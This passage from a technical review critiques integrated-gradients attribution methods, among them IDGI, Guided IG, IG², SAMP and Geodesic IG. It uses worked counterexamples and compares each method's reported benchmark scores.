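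Kamalov and colleagues' claim about noise is weaker. They model each gradient as a smooth signal plus noise that is unrelated from one point to the next, and they prove that uniform starts cut the variance of the scores to a third. In simulations with a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoid function of three variables, the ratio was between 0.334 and 0.339. But the weight also shrinks the scores, by half if the signal is constant along the line. Halving the IG scores directly would cut their variance to a quarter, so with a constant signal, the noise in Path-Sampled IG is about 15% larger relative to the size of the scores. The noise model is also doubtful, since the Guided IG paper found that gradients at distant points on the line tend to point in similar directions. Kamalov and colleagues report no test on a neural network.

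### Dividing each change by squared gradients

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), proposed by Yang and colleagues, keeps only the part of each step that points along the gradient. That part moves feature i by an amount proportional to vᵢ, the gradient's component for that feature. The integral multiplies this movement by vᵢ again, so each feature's share of the change in output is proportional to vᵢ².

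The shares add up to 1 at every step, so completeness holds with any number of steps. In the one-variable example, five steps give exactly 1, while IG gives 1.2 with the same samples. However, the sum can no longer be used to check accuracy, because it is correct even when the individual shares are wrong. The formula also divides by zero if the gradient is zero at the start of a step over which the output changes.

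Squaring removes the sign of each gradient. While the output of F rises, its gradient is (4, 3, −3), so the shares are 16/34, 9/34 and 9/34. The feature x₃ lowers the output but gets the same positive score as x₂, which raises it. A score can be negative only if the output falls somewhere along the line, and then every feature with a non-zero gradient there loses credit.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity, but argue that people usually want to explain complex networks rather than combinations of models. Yet IDGI gives wrong attributions even for a linear model. For x₁ + 2x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every path method gives (1, 2), but IDGI gives (0.6, 2.4) because it assigns four times the attribution to an effect twice as large.

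IDGI's formula also leaves out the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ. For F with the baseline (0, 1, 1), IG gives (1, 0, 0) and IDGI gives (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). IDGI can therefore credit pixels that equal their baseline value, which IG cannot, but here it gives over half of the credit to features that never changed. Its scores also depend on the units. For x₁ + x₂, recording x₂ in units a tenth as large changes the scores from (1, 1) to (1.98, 0.02). This dependence matters more for tabular data than for images, whose pixels share a scale.

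In the original tests, on eleven ImageNet classifiers with 200 steps, IDGI raised IG's insertion score by 0.08 to 0.15. It also improved Guided IG and Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the tests on ten of these architectures with 128 steps, and IDGI again raised IG's insertion score on all ten. But on ResNet-152 it lowered IG's AIC from 0.352 to 0.345 and its SIC from 0.260 to 0.240. It also slightly lowered Blur IG's insertion score on three networks. Singhi and Kumari suspect that the cause is residual connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers. They didn't test this, and IDGI improved IG on other networks with such connections.

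The reproduction confirms the direction of the result better than its size. On ResNet-50, IG's insertion score was 0.338 in the original paper and 0.062 in the reproduction. The reproduction's smaller number of steps can't explain the gap, because going from 64 to 128 steps raised the score only from 0.059 to 0.062. The two teams did use pre-trained networks from different software libraries.

IDGI needs more steps than IG. On DenseNet-169, its insertion score rose from 0.268 with 32 steps to 0.359 with 64 and 0.388 with 128, while IG's stayed between 0.125 and 0.130. Singhi and Kumari trace this to IDGI's assumption that the output changes linearly as the input moves along the gradient, which is accurate only for small steps.

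The evidence on localisation conflicts. Yang and colleagues found that IDGI matched the marked objects better than IG on all eleven networks, but Myana and colleagues found it the worst of six methods on all six of their networks. The difference may come from the thresholds used to turn scores into a region. Yang's team chose the best threshold for each image in its F1 test, while Myana's team scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over fixed thresholds. Squaring concentrates the scores in a few isolated pixels, so hardly any others pass a fixed threshold, even if the pixels are ranked well.

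How stable IDGI appears relative to IG also depends on the measure. Singhi and Kumari found that JPEG compression of the image changed IDGI's scores far less than IG's, but they compared raw scores, and IDGI's are usually smaller to begin with. On the relative measure used by Myana and colleagues, IG scored 19 to 134 and IDGI scored 13 to 19.

### Spreading the credit with an entropy term

Entropy-Regularized IG, which Myana and colleagues published in November 2026, softens the squared-gradient rule. At each point on the line, it chooses non-negative shares wᵢ that add up to 1 and are as even as possible, while still favouring features with steep gradients. Formally, the shares maximise the entropy −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ subject to Σ wᵢvᵢ² ≥ γ, where γ is a chosen threshold. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero makes ln wᵢ equal to a constant plus a multiple of vᵢ², so

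wᵢ = exp(vᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ²/τ).

This is a softmax of the squared gradients with temperature τ. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the feature with the steepest gradient, and a very high one gives every feature the same share. In practice, the researchers fixed τ rather than γ for the whole line, and found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

Completeness holds because the shares add up to 1. Linearity fails, and the sign of each gradient disappears, as in IDGI. The method also breaks the dummy axiom, which IDGI keeps, because a feature with zero gradient still contributes exp(0) = 1 to the softmax. For example, if f = x₁, which ignores x₂, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at temperature 3 gives scores of 0.58 and 0.42. Multiplying f by 10 changes the scores to 10 and almost exactly 0. The same temperature can therefore split the attribution very differently for logits and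 probabilities.

The method led its best rival by an average of only 0.44% on insertion, deletion and AIC across the six ImageNet networks. Its advantage in localisation was larger. The overlap between the marked region and the object, divided by their combined area, was 0.11–0.16, compared with 0.02–0.08 for IG.

Even those overlaps are low. On the transformer DeiT3, IDGI marks almost nothing yet classifies 65% of the pixels correctly, so the objects must cover about 35% of the image. Marking every pixel as part of the object would score about 0.35, three times the 0.118 of Entropy-Regularized IG. A map can therefore score a higher overlap on this test just by marking more of the image.

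The stability results need similar care. The scores changed 31 to 200 times less than those of the next-best method in absolute terms, but 1.4 to 13 times less relative to the size of the scores. Myana and colleagues prove that part of the limit on how much the scores can change shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. But a high enough temperature gives every pixel the same score, and the map is then very stable because it contains almost no information about individual pixels. Their noise measure has the same problem, since it improved steadily as the temperature rose, while fidelity and localisation peaked at intermediate temperatures. The researchers warn that low noise and high stability don't establish that an explanation is faithful.

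They also tried lowering the temperature along the line from 10¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, so that the shares were nearly even at the baseline and highly concentrated at the input. Deletion scores got worse by 0.20 to 0.35 on all six networks. The schedule was extreme, but the result is a reason for caution about any method that relies on gradients near the input.

A signed variant multiplies each share by the sign of vᵢ. For F, it gives about (0.84, 0.08, −0.08). Features with zero gradient now score zero, but the scores no longer sum to the change in output. The variant increased the overlap with objects to 0.18–0.25 and lowered the insertion score by 0.04 to 0.30. Its accuracy at classifying individual pixels also fell, to about 0.5, which suggests it marks much more of the background as well.

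### Exact sums for decision trees

If a model is defined piecewise, the integral can be computed piece by piece instead of on an even grid. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between the boundaries of each piece, so multiplying one gradient sample from each piece by the length of that piece and adding the results gives the exact integral, though finding all the pieces is difficult.

Decision trees make this easy. A tree asks a series of questions such as "is x₁ above 0.5?" and returns a fixed number for each combination of answers. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the output jumps. Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, shows that the IG integral then becomes a sum of jumps, each credited to the feature whose threshold the line crosses. The line crosses a threshold c on feature i at

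α = (c − x′ᵢ) / (xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

and the jump counts only if the line is in the branch of the tree that asks this question.

Suppose a tree returns 0 if x₁ is below 0.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, it returns 2 when x₂ is below 0.8 and 5 otherwise. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses the first threshold at α = 0.5 and the second at α = 0.8. The output jumps by 2 at the first crossing and by 3 at the second, so the scores are (2, 3). Completeness holds because the jumps add up to the total change. Each jump keeps its sign, and linearity lets the method add up the scores of many trees. The scores still depend on the path, since moving x₂ first would give (5, 0).

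An ordinary numerical sum does badly on such models. For a one-variable tree with five thresholds and a total change of 1, a sum using gradients estimated from small differences gave 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 20 or 100, and 1.008 with 1,000. Hentschel also tested an ensemble of trees that predicts house prices from 292 features. With 1,000 points, the median gap between the summed scores and the change in output was 86% of that change, and scoring 100 houses took 2,764 seconds. The exact method scored all 2,930 houses in 0.0082 seconds.

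A second version works without access to the trees' structure. It evaluates the model at points along the line and looks for intervals where the output changes. Within each of these, it moves one feature at a time to find the one responsible. The total is exact on any grid, but the division among features is reliable only if each interval contains a single crossing. If two jumps in the same interval cancel, the method misses both.

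When the line crosses several thresholds at the same point, Hentschel suggests averaging over the possible crossing orders, and considers such ties rare. They would be common in a table of yes/no features with an all-zero baseline. If every split on such a feature is at 0.5, all the features that change from 0 to 1 cross their thresholds together at α = 0.5, and the scores depend entirely on the rule for ties.

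## Paths that follow the model's gradients

Adaptive paths leave the straight line that the methods in the previous section follow. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient at the current point and uses it to choose the next one. Adaptive methods differ in which features they change first, and their rules can produce opposite scores for the same model.

### Guided IG moves the flattest features first

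The method in *Guided Integrated Gradients* tries to minimise the total score that builds up along the path, counting positive and negative contributions alike:

ℓ(γ) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t)| dt.

By completeness, ℓ is at least the absolute change in output, and equals it when no contributions cancel. For the earlier function G = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₁(x₂ − x₃), ℓ is 4 on the straight line and 1 on a path that moves x₁ last. For x₁x₂, ℓ is 1 on every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so all of these paths are equally good under the objective.

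Finding the best path would require knowing the model's gradient everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule instead. At each point, it moves the unfinished feature with the smallest absolute partial derivative, or all such features if several are tied. Moving one pixel value at a time would take too long, so the practical version works in T steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Select the 10% of unfinished pixel values with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
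3. Move them towards their final values until the image has covered 1/T of the total distance, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences. If they all arrive too early, select the next 10% using the same gradient.
4. Add each value's movement times its partial derivative to its score, then return to the first step.

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey reverse the rule by describing a path that follows the steepest partial derivative. Under the original rule, features with steep partial derivatives move last, when most other features have already reached their final values.

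The straight line fixes all of IG's points in advance, so a computer can process them in one batch. Guided IG needs the gradient at the current image before it can compute the next one, so the steps for a single input must run one after another, though different inputs can still run in parallel.

Guided IG gives (1, 0, 0) for G and also for H = min(1, 4x₁) + 12x₁(1 − x₁)(x₂ − x₃). As shown earlier, these scores are appropriate for H but omit real effects of x₂ and x₃ in G. The rule can't distinguish the two functions because both have the gradient (4, 0, 0) at the baseline and keep it while x₂ and x₃ move.

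The rule can also break completeness, which the paper claims for its method. An example is max(x₁, x₂ − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 3). At first x₁ determines the output, so x₂ has a zero gradient and moves. Once x₂ passes 1, it determines the output, so the rule moves x₁ until x₁ determines the output again. The path zigzags along the line where the two terms are equal. The output rises by 2 along this line, but neither feature gets credit for the rise because each moves only when its own gradient is zero. The final scores are about (1, 0), although they should add up to 3, and smaller steps don't fix the shortfall.

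A slightly smoothed maximum with small enough steps would give about (2, 1). But the greedy rule tends to lead paths onto creases, because a feature keeps moving until its gradient is no longer the smallest. Users should therefore check whether the scores sum to the change in output.

### Anchors

Each feature moves only towards its final value, so the path is monotone. But its Euclidean length can be up to √N times that of the straight line, where N is the number of features. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 388 times. A long path is harder to integrate accurately and may pass through images unlike any in the training data.

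Anchors limit the detour. The algorithm divides the straight line into K + 1 equal segments, runs Guided IG on each and adds up the scores, so the path has to return to the line at K points. With more anchors, the result gets closer to IG. Anchors also allow some parallel computation, since every segment starts at a known point. (A later version of Guided IG keeps the path near realistic data instead.)

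### Results on photographs and retinal images

The 2021 experiments used 200 steps and, unless stated otherwise, a black baseline. They covered about 4,000 ImageNet images for each of three networks, up to 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retinal images with a network that grades diabetic retinopathy. The localisation score in the table is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region has a higher attribution than a random one outside it, so random attributions would score 0.5.

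| Localisation score | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images, ResNet | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

On photographs, Guided IG without anchors beats IG by 0.04 to 0.08. The edge detector, which ignores the network entirely, also beats IG on Open Images and comes within 0.024 of Guided IG there. On ImageNet, averaging ordinary IG over noisy copies of the image scored 0.742 to 0.781, higher than Guided IG, which changes the path.

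On retinal images, the score falls from 0.833 with IG to 0.619 with Guided IG, below the edge detector's score. With 20 anchors, it rises to 0.863. The paper doesn't explain the drop. More anchors slightly lowered the score on ImageNet but greatly raised it on retinal images, so someone with a new kind of data and no marked regions can't tell how many to use. The researchers suggest 20 as a default.

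The gain also depends on the baseline. On Open Images, Guided IG without anchors outperforms IG by 0.073 with a black baseline, but by only 0.007 when both methods average over two random baselines. On SIC, a variant of the insertion test, Guided IG scores 0.634 on Open Images without anchors and 0.734 with 40 anchors, compared with 0.694 for IG.

*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided IG had a higher SIC score than IG on ResNet-50 but a lower one on two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

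### The closed-path test

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so *Guided Integrated Gradients* proposes a case in which they should be zero. In this case, the path starts at an image, passes through two random points and returns to the image. The paper defines the correct attribution as the average over all possible paths. Every closed path has a reverse that cancels it, so the correct attribution for each feature would be zero.

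The researchers computed the scores along each side of 10,000 such triangles, 50 for each of 200 images. IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided IG, depending on the network.

A method that returned only zeros would get a perfect result on this test, and halving every score would cut the error to a quarter. Guided IG is designed to accumulate small scores, so it has an advantage here whether or not its scores are more accurate.

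The target of zero is also questionable. Suppose the path for the function x₁x₂ goes around the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back. Only one feature changes along each side, so by completeness, every monotone path method gives x₁ a total of −1 and x₂ a total of 1. These scores reflect the interaction between the features, but the test would count them as errors. The average over all paths is also not well defined, because paths that circle repeatedly can give scores of any size.

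### How a tiny term can change the scores

Guided IG also loses linearity, sometimes abruptly. For x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), both partial derivatives are zero at the baseline. The exact rule moves tied features together, and their derivatives stay equal along the diagonal, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2), as with IG. The paper's proof of symmetry relies on this rule for ties. (Sarpong and Commey say that Guided IG loses symmetry.)

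Adding a small term e·x₁, where e is positive, makes the partial derivatives x₂ + e for x₁ and x₁ for x₂. At the baseline they are e and 0, so x₂ moves first. Its derivative stays at 0 while that of x₁ grows, so x₂ goes all the way to 1 and receives a score of 0. Then x₁ moves with a derivative of 1 + e, and the final scores are (1 + e, 0).

The term e·x₁ alone gives (e, 0) on every path, so linearity would require (1/2 + e, 1/2). Adding e·x₂ instead of e·x₁ gives (0, 1 + e). Two models whose outputs differ by at most e between the baseline and the input can therefore have almost opposite attributions. When someone compares a network before and after a little extra training, the attributions may change far more than the network did.

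Anchors reduce the jump. With K anchors, x₂ scores K/(2(K + 1)), which is 0 without anchors, 0.25 with one and 0.476 with 20.

### IG² builds the path and the baseline together

IG², which Zhuo and Ge published in 2024, starts at the input and moves away from it. The user picks a reference r, a real example from another class. The algorithm then changes the input so that the network's internal representation of it becomes more like that of r. With h for the activations in the second-to-last layer and δ for the total change so far, each step computes

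g = ∂‖h(x + δ) − h(r)‖/∂x

and subtracts ηg/‖g‖ from δ, where η is the step size. The images along the way form the path, called GradPath, and the last one is the baseline, called GradCF. IG² then integrates the gradient of the output from GradCF back to the input. Each contribution multiplies the gradient of the output by a step that is itself a gradient, hence the name.

Zhuo and Ge illustrated the idea with handwritten digits. They explained a 1 using 7s as references and shifted the 1 to different positions. The highlighted area at its top left, where a stroke would turn it into a 7, moved with the digit. The attributions from Expected Gradients, which used the 7s themselves as baselines, didn't move with it.

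Unlike Guided IG, GradPath can move a feature's value in one direction and then back, so guarantees that require a monotone path don't apply. Implementation invariance holds only if the two networks that compute the same function also have the same representation h. If we multiply one activation in h by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the output stays the same for every input, but that activation now dominates the distance, so the path, the baseline and the scores can all change.

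The search resembles an adversarial attack, as Zhuo and Ge acknowledge, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. They argue that GradCF stays close to real data because its representation approaches that of a real example. That closeness isn't guaranteed, since very different images can have similar representations.

### Does a backup cause deserve credit?

Zhuo and Ge demonstrate their path on max(x₁, x₂ − 1) with input (3, 3) and reference (0, 0), using the output itself as the representation. At the input, x₁ determines the output, so the path first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2. The two terms are then equal, and the path follows the line x₁ = x₂ − 1 to (0, 1), where the output is 0, as it is at the reference.

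The exact integral gives x₁ a score of 1 for the first stretch and adds 1 to each feature for the crease, for a total of (2, 1). IG gives (3, 0), even with the same baseline, (0, 1), so the difference here comes from the path alone. In practice, the result depends on how the algorithm computes the sum. The published formula uses the gradient at the start of each step, which counts the crease twice and gives about (3, 2). Zhuo and Ge also allow the gradient at the end of each step, which gives about (1, 0). The average of these two results matches the exact integral.

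Zhuo and Ge find it counterintuitive that IG gives x₂ no credit. Resetting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 3, so x₂ isn't needed for the current output. But x₂ is a backup cause, because it keeps the output at 2 when x₁ is reset to 0.

IG's attribution suits someone who wants to know which feature currently determines the output, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what to remove to bring the output to zero. For example, if a classifier recognises a dog by either its face or its collar, a developer who removes the face may be surprised that the classifier still predicts a dog.

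A photograph may also contain many cues that the network would use only if others were missing, and crediting all these backups makes it harder to see what drives this particular prediction. Completeness doesn't determine how much credit a backup gets, since x₂ can score anything from 0 to 2 on monotone paths from (0, 0). The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over both orders, also gives (2, 1). This is some independent support for splitting the credit as GradPath does.

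The deletion test favours methods that give credit to backups. After the test removes the main cause, the output stays high until the backup is removed too. A method can therefore score better than IG on this test because it measures something different, even if IG's scores contain no noise.

### How much of the gain comes from the path

On ImageNet with the classifier Inception-v3, IG² did best on all three of these measures:

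| Method | Localisation | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

Expected Gradients is the fairest comparison for IG² because its baselines came from the same distribution as IG²'s references. IG² has a clear advantage over Expected Gradients in localisation and insertion but almost none in deletion. The two methods differed by only 0.001 to 0.002 on a task that classifies questions by the type of answer they need.

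Zhuo and Ge used wafer maps, which show the defective chips on a disc of silicon, to separate the effects of path and baseline. Defect-free wafers are natural references for these maps.

| Path | Baseline | Localisation | Insertion | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight line | Training data | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight line | GradCF | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
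| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
| Guided IG | Training data | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | GradCF | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| GradPath | GradCF | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

On wafer maps, replacing the black baseline with GradCF raises the localisation score of the straight line by 0.113, and switching to GradPath adds only 0.004. The baseline also accounts for 0.020 of the 0.025 improvement in deletion. The path contributes more to insertion, adding 0.056 compared with 0.013 from the baseline. The researchers didn't repeat this ablation on ImageNet, where IG² had its largest lead.

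The choice of reference also affects the localisation score. For ImageNet images with distracting objects, references from classes that the network found plausible scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for references from other classes. For objects on plain backgrounds, references from plausible classes scored lower, at 0.755 compared with 0.781. Zhuo and Ge usually average over about ten references, so IG² takes 10 to 20 times as long as IG and about three times as long as Guided IG.

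When Henry and colleagues tested IG² with random references, its lead largely disappeared. On Inception-v3, the network used in the original ImageNet test, its SIC score was 0.54 and IG's was 0.56. In the pointing game on lung scans, IG² succeeded 34% of the time, while IG succeeded 94% of the time.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan, Li and Zhu introduced Adversarial Gradient Integration in 2021. It runs an adversarial attack on the input image, changing it in small steps that raise the output for a wrong class until the network predicts that class. The resulting image is the baseline. The method then integrates the gradient of the original class's output along the attack's path, from the adversarial image back to the input. It repeats this for several wrong classes and adds up the scores, so their total is the sum of the drops in the original class's output across all the attacks.

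According to *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), adversarial baselines remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline for each task. But the baseline still depends on which incorrect classes, step size and stopping rule the user chooses. *DMS* (2024), a paper on adversarial attacks, also lists the lack of a reference point as an advantage, but cautions that the method may perform poorly on complex functions with many input features.

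The earlier warning about baselines close to the input applies here. If the attack changes every pixel by the same small amount at each step, the scores may reflect the model's general sensitivity rather than the evidence in the image.

### SAMP moves the most influential pixels first

The Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP) reverses the order used by Guided IG. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that a good path should concentrate the attribution on a few features. Their Concentration Principle selects the path whose attribution scores have the highest variance. For three features that share a total attribution of 1, it favours (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

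Searching every order would be impossible for an image, so SAMP is also greedy. For each unfinished pixel, it multiplies the partial derivative by the distance left to travel, which estimates how much finishing the pixel would change the output. It moves the pixels with the largest products to their final values, adds those products to the pixels' scores, and repeats. The improved version, SAMP++, limits the length of each step and replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. Because the scores also use this average, they only approximate a path integral unless the steps are very small.

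A more concentrated attribution is not necessarily more accurate. For x₁x₂, the principle ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) above (1/2, 1/2) but gives no basis for choosing between the two features. Both the principle and Guided IG are meant to produce clearer attributions, but they lead to opposite extremes for G. Among the paths considered earlier, the principle selects the one that gives (1, 3, −3), while Guided IG gives (1, 0, 0).

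Zhang and colleagues state that SAMP satisfies linearity, but the earlier counterexample, in which the feature with the steeper slope moved first, applies to SAMP too.

On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, SAMP++ had an insertion score of 1.116, compared with 0.725 for IG and 0.699 for Guided IG. Its deletion score was 0.145, compared with 0.197 for IG and 0.167 for Guided IG. The scores can exceed 1 because the researchers divide each logit by the logit of the full image.

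These tests closely resemble the algorithm. SAMP builds one path from a blurred image by restoring the most influential pixels, much as the insertion test does, and another towards a black image by deleting pixels, like the deletion test. It then adds the two sets of scores. Using only the restoring path raised the insertion score from 1.056 to 1.330, and using only the deleting path improved the deletion score from 0.159 to 0.108. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAMP scores best when its baselines match those of the tests.

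The deletion score also depends on step size. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, limiting each step to 1/200 of the total distance instead of 1/10 worsened the score from 0.159 to 0.279, which is worse than IG's. Shorter steps should approximate the integral better, so part of SAMP's advantage on deletion comes from its coarse steps. The pointing game doesn't resemble the algorithm as deletion does, and SAMP++ had a smaller lead there, scoring 80.8% compared with 76.3% for IG and 72.8% for Guided IG.

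### Self-Guided IG follows random steps downhill

Self-Guided IG, which Henry and colleagues call SIGMA, doesn't require the user to supply a baseline or a reference. At each step, it assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel at random and runs the network on two copies of the image, one shifted slightly in that pattern and the other in the opposite direction. It then moves the image in the direction that lowers the probability of the predicted class, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two results. It stops when the probability falls below 1% and averages the scores over seven runs.

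The image at the end of each run looks like a noisy copy of the original. It serves as a baseline that the algorithm finds, so the user doesn't have to choose one.

The scores come from ordinary gradients. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and pₖ is the probability there, feature i scores

Σₖ gₖ,ᵢ × (pₖ₋₁ − pₖ) / Σⱼ gₖ,ⱼ.

Each step's scores therefore add up to the drop in probability, which gives completeness by construction. But the formula leaves out how far each feature moved, so it isn't a path integral. The scores can also be unstable, because positive and negative gradients may nearly cancel in the denominator. For a drop of 0.1, a gradient of (1, −0.9) gives scores of (1, −0.9), but a gradient of (1, −1.1) gives (−1, 1.1). The small change in the second component reverses the sign of both scores, though they still add up to 0.1.

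Henry and colleagues compared the methods by SIC score on 1,000 images per dataset. They used 200 steps and a black baseline for IG and Guided IG.

| SIC score | IG | Guided IG | IG² | Self-Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.73 | not tested | 0.75 |
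| Lung scans, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Baggage X-rays, Inception-v3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Self-Guided IG leads on all five tests with convolutional networks, though usually by only 0.01 or 0.02. On the transformer, plain IG has the highest score. The researchers left IG² out of that test because it didn't produce meaningful attributions there.

Self-Guided IG localised better than IG on baggage X-rays but worse on lung scans. On the X-rays, the pixel with the highest attribution fell inside the marked region for 58% of images with Self-Guided IG and 23% with IG. On the lung scans, it did so for 58% with Self-Guided IG and 94% with IG.

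## Shortest paths under a distance defined by the model

Guided IG and SAMP choose each step from the gradient at the current point, without comparing whole paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) introduces Geodesic Integrated Gradients (Geodesic IG), which instead gives every path a length that depends on the model and integrates the gradients along the shortest one.

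A metric is a rule that gives a length to every small step, and a geodesic is a shortest path under that rule. On a globe, for example, the geodesics are arcs of great circles. Geodesic IG defines the length of a small step δ as |∇f · δ|, which is approximately how much the output changes over the step. The length of a whole path is then

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt.

A path's length here is the total amount by which the model's output rises and falls along it. If the output goes from 0 up to 3 and back down to 1, the length is 5. No path can be shorter than the size of the overall change in output, so a shortest path has no needless rises and falls. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) also follows geodesics, but on a surface learned from the data.

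### The half-moons example

Salek and Enguehard's main example is a small ReLU network that separates two crescent-shaped clouds of points in a plane. They trained it until its output was almost flat except for a steep rise at the boundary between the clouds. With a baseline of (−0.5, −0.5), completeness gives all points in the upper crescent nearly the same total. But IG divided that total very differently from point to point, sometimes giving one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one. This happened where the straight line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region.

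A simpler function shows the cause. Let

R(x₁, x₂) = min(1, max(0, 5(x₁ + x₂) − 2)).

The output is 0 until x₁ + x₂ reaches 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6 and then stays at 1. The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, −2) crosses the rise at a shallow angle, and x₁ increases by 0.6 while x₂ falls by 0.4 during the crossing. Both partial derivatives are 5 on the rise, so IG attributes 3 to x₁ and −2 to x₂. A path that crosses the rise at right angles attributes 0.5 to each input.

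Salek and Enguehard regard the uneven scores as artefacts, because the model gives all these points nearly the same output. But the points lie in different directions from the baseline, so their features don't necessarily deserve equal credit. In R, lowering x₂ never raises the output, so on every monotone path from (0, 0) to (3, −2) its score is zero or negative. The path that crosses at right angles gives x₂ a score of 0.5 only because x₂ rises during the crossing and falls afterwards, where the output is flat.

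### Every rising path is equally short

For a single output, this metric is degenerate, meaning that some steps, such as those at right angles to the gradient, change the input but have zero length. If the output never falls along a path, the path's length equals the change in output, which is the minimum for any path between the same endpoints. The straight line for R is therefore a geodesic, and IG's scores of (3, −2) are also valid Geodesic IG scores.

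For the function x₁x₂, every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length 1, so a geodesic can split the attribution in any way from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This also undermines the paper's proof that Geodesic IG preserves symmetry, because moving x₁ first is a shortest path that gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, even though the two features are interchangeable.

The metric doesn't penalize saturated stretches either, because a flat output adds no length. For the earlier function G = min(1, 4x₁) + 3x₁(x₂ − x₃), the straight line and the two paths that move x₂ and x₃ together, before or after x₁, all have length 1 but give different scores.

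The February 2026 revision of the paper acknowledges that the metric is degenerate. It says that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but that this caused no practical problems in the experiments. However, x₁x₂ has a non-zero gradient everywhere except at the origin, so the problem isn't confined to flat regions.

Trying to fix this by adding a small term for ordinary distance, so that a step has length √((∇f · δ)² + λ|δ|²) for some small λ, makes the cancellation worse for R. The path's length must include the rise in output anyway, so extra distance covered during the rise adds almost nothing to it, while distance on the flat parts adds √λ per unit. The shortest path therefore goes straight to the rise, travels a long way along it, and leaves by the shortest route. As λ shrinks towards zero, the scores approach (13, −12).

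*FRInGe* measures how much a step changes the probabilities of all classes, which leaves fewer directions with zero length than using fewer outputs would. With 1,000 classes, however, these probabilities can vary in at most 999 independent ways, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a typical image, so most directions still have zero length. *FRInGe* adds a damping term and, for images, a preference for smooth changes. The path then depends partly on how the input is represented.

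### No-Cancellation Completeness

Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, which requires the absolute scores to add up to the size of the change in output:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|.

They first called it Strong Completeness and renamed it No-Cancellation Completeness in the revision. Their theorem, which states that a path method satisfies this equation if and only if its path is a geodesic, is false in both directions.

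For the function x₁ − x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight line, so the line is a geodesic. But the function is a sum of one-feature functions, so every path gives scores of (2, −1). Their absolute values add up to 3 while the output changes by only 1, so no path method can satisfy the axiom here. IDGI, which is not a path method, satisfies it with scores of (0.5, 0.5), but only by giving a positive score to x₂, which lowered the output.

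Conversely, the equation can hold for a path that is not a geodesic. For x₁ + x₂, one path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x₁ to 2, lowers it to 1 and then raises x₂ to 1. The output goes from 0 to 2, down to 1 and back to 2, so the path has length 4 instead of the minimum of 2. The scores are still (1, 1), and their absolute values add up to the change in output, which is 2.

The error in the proof is the claim that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. If that were true, each feature's contribution would be proportional to its squared partial derivative, as in IDGI, and no two features could have scores of opposite sign. But the standard geodesic equation requires inverting the metric's matrix, ∇f∇fᵀ, which has no inverse when there is more than one feature. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, a path from (0, 0) that runs parallel to the gradient can reach (1, −1) but not (2, 1).

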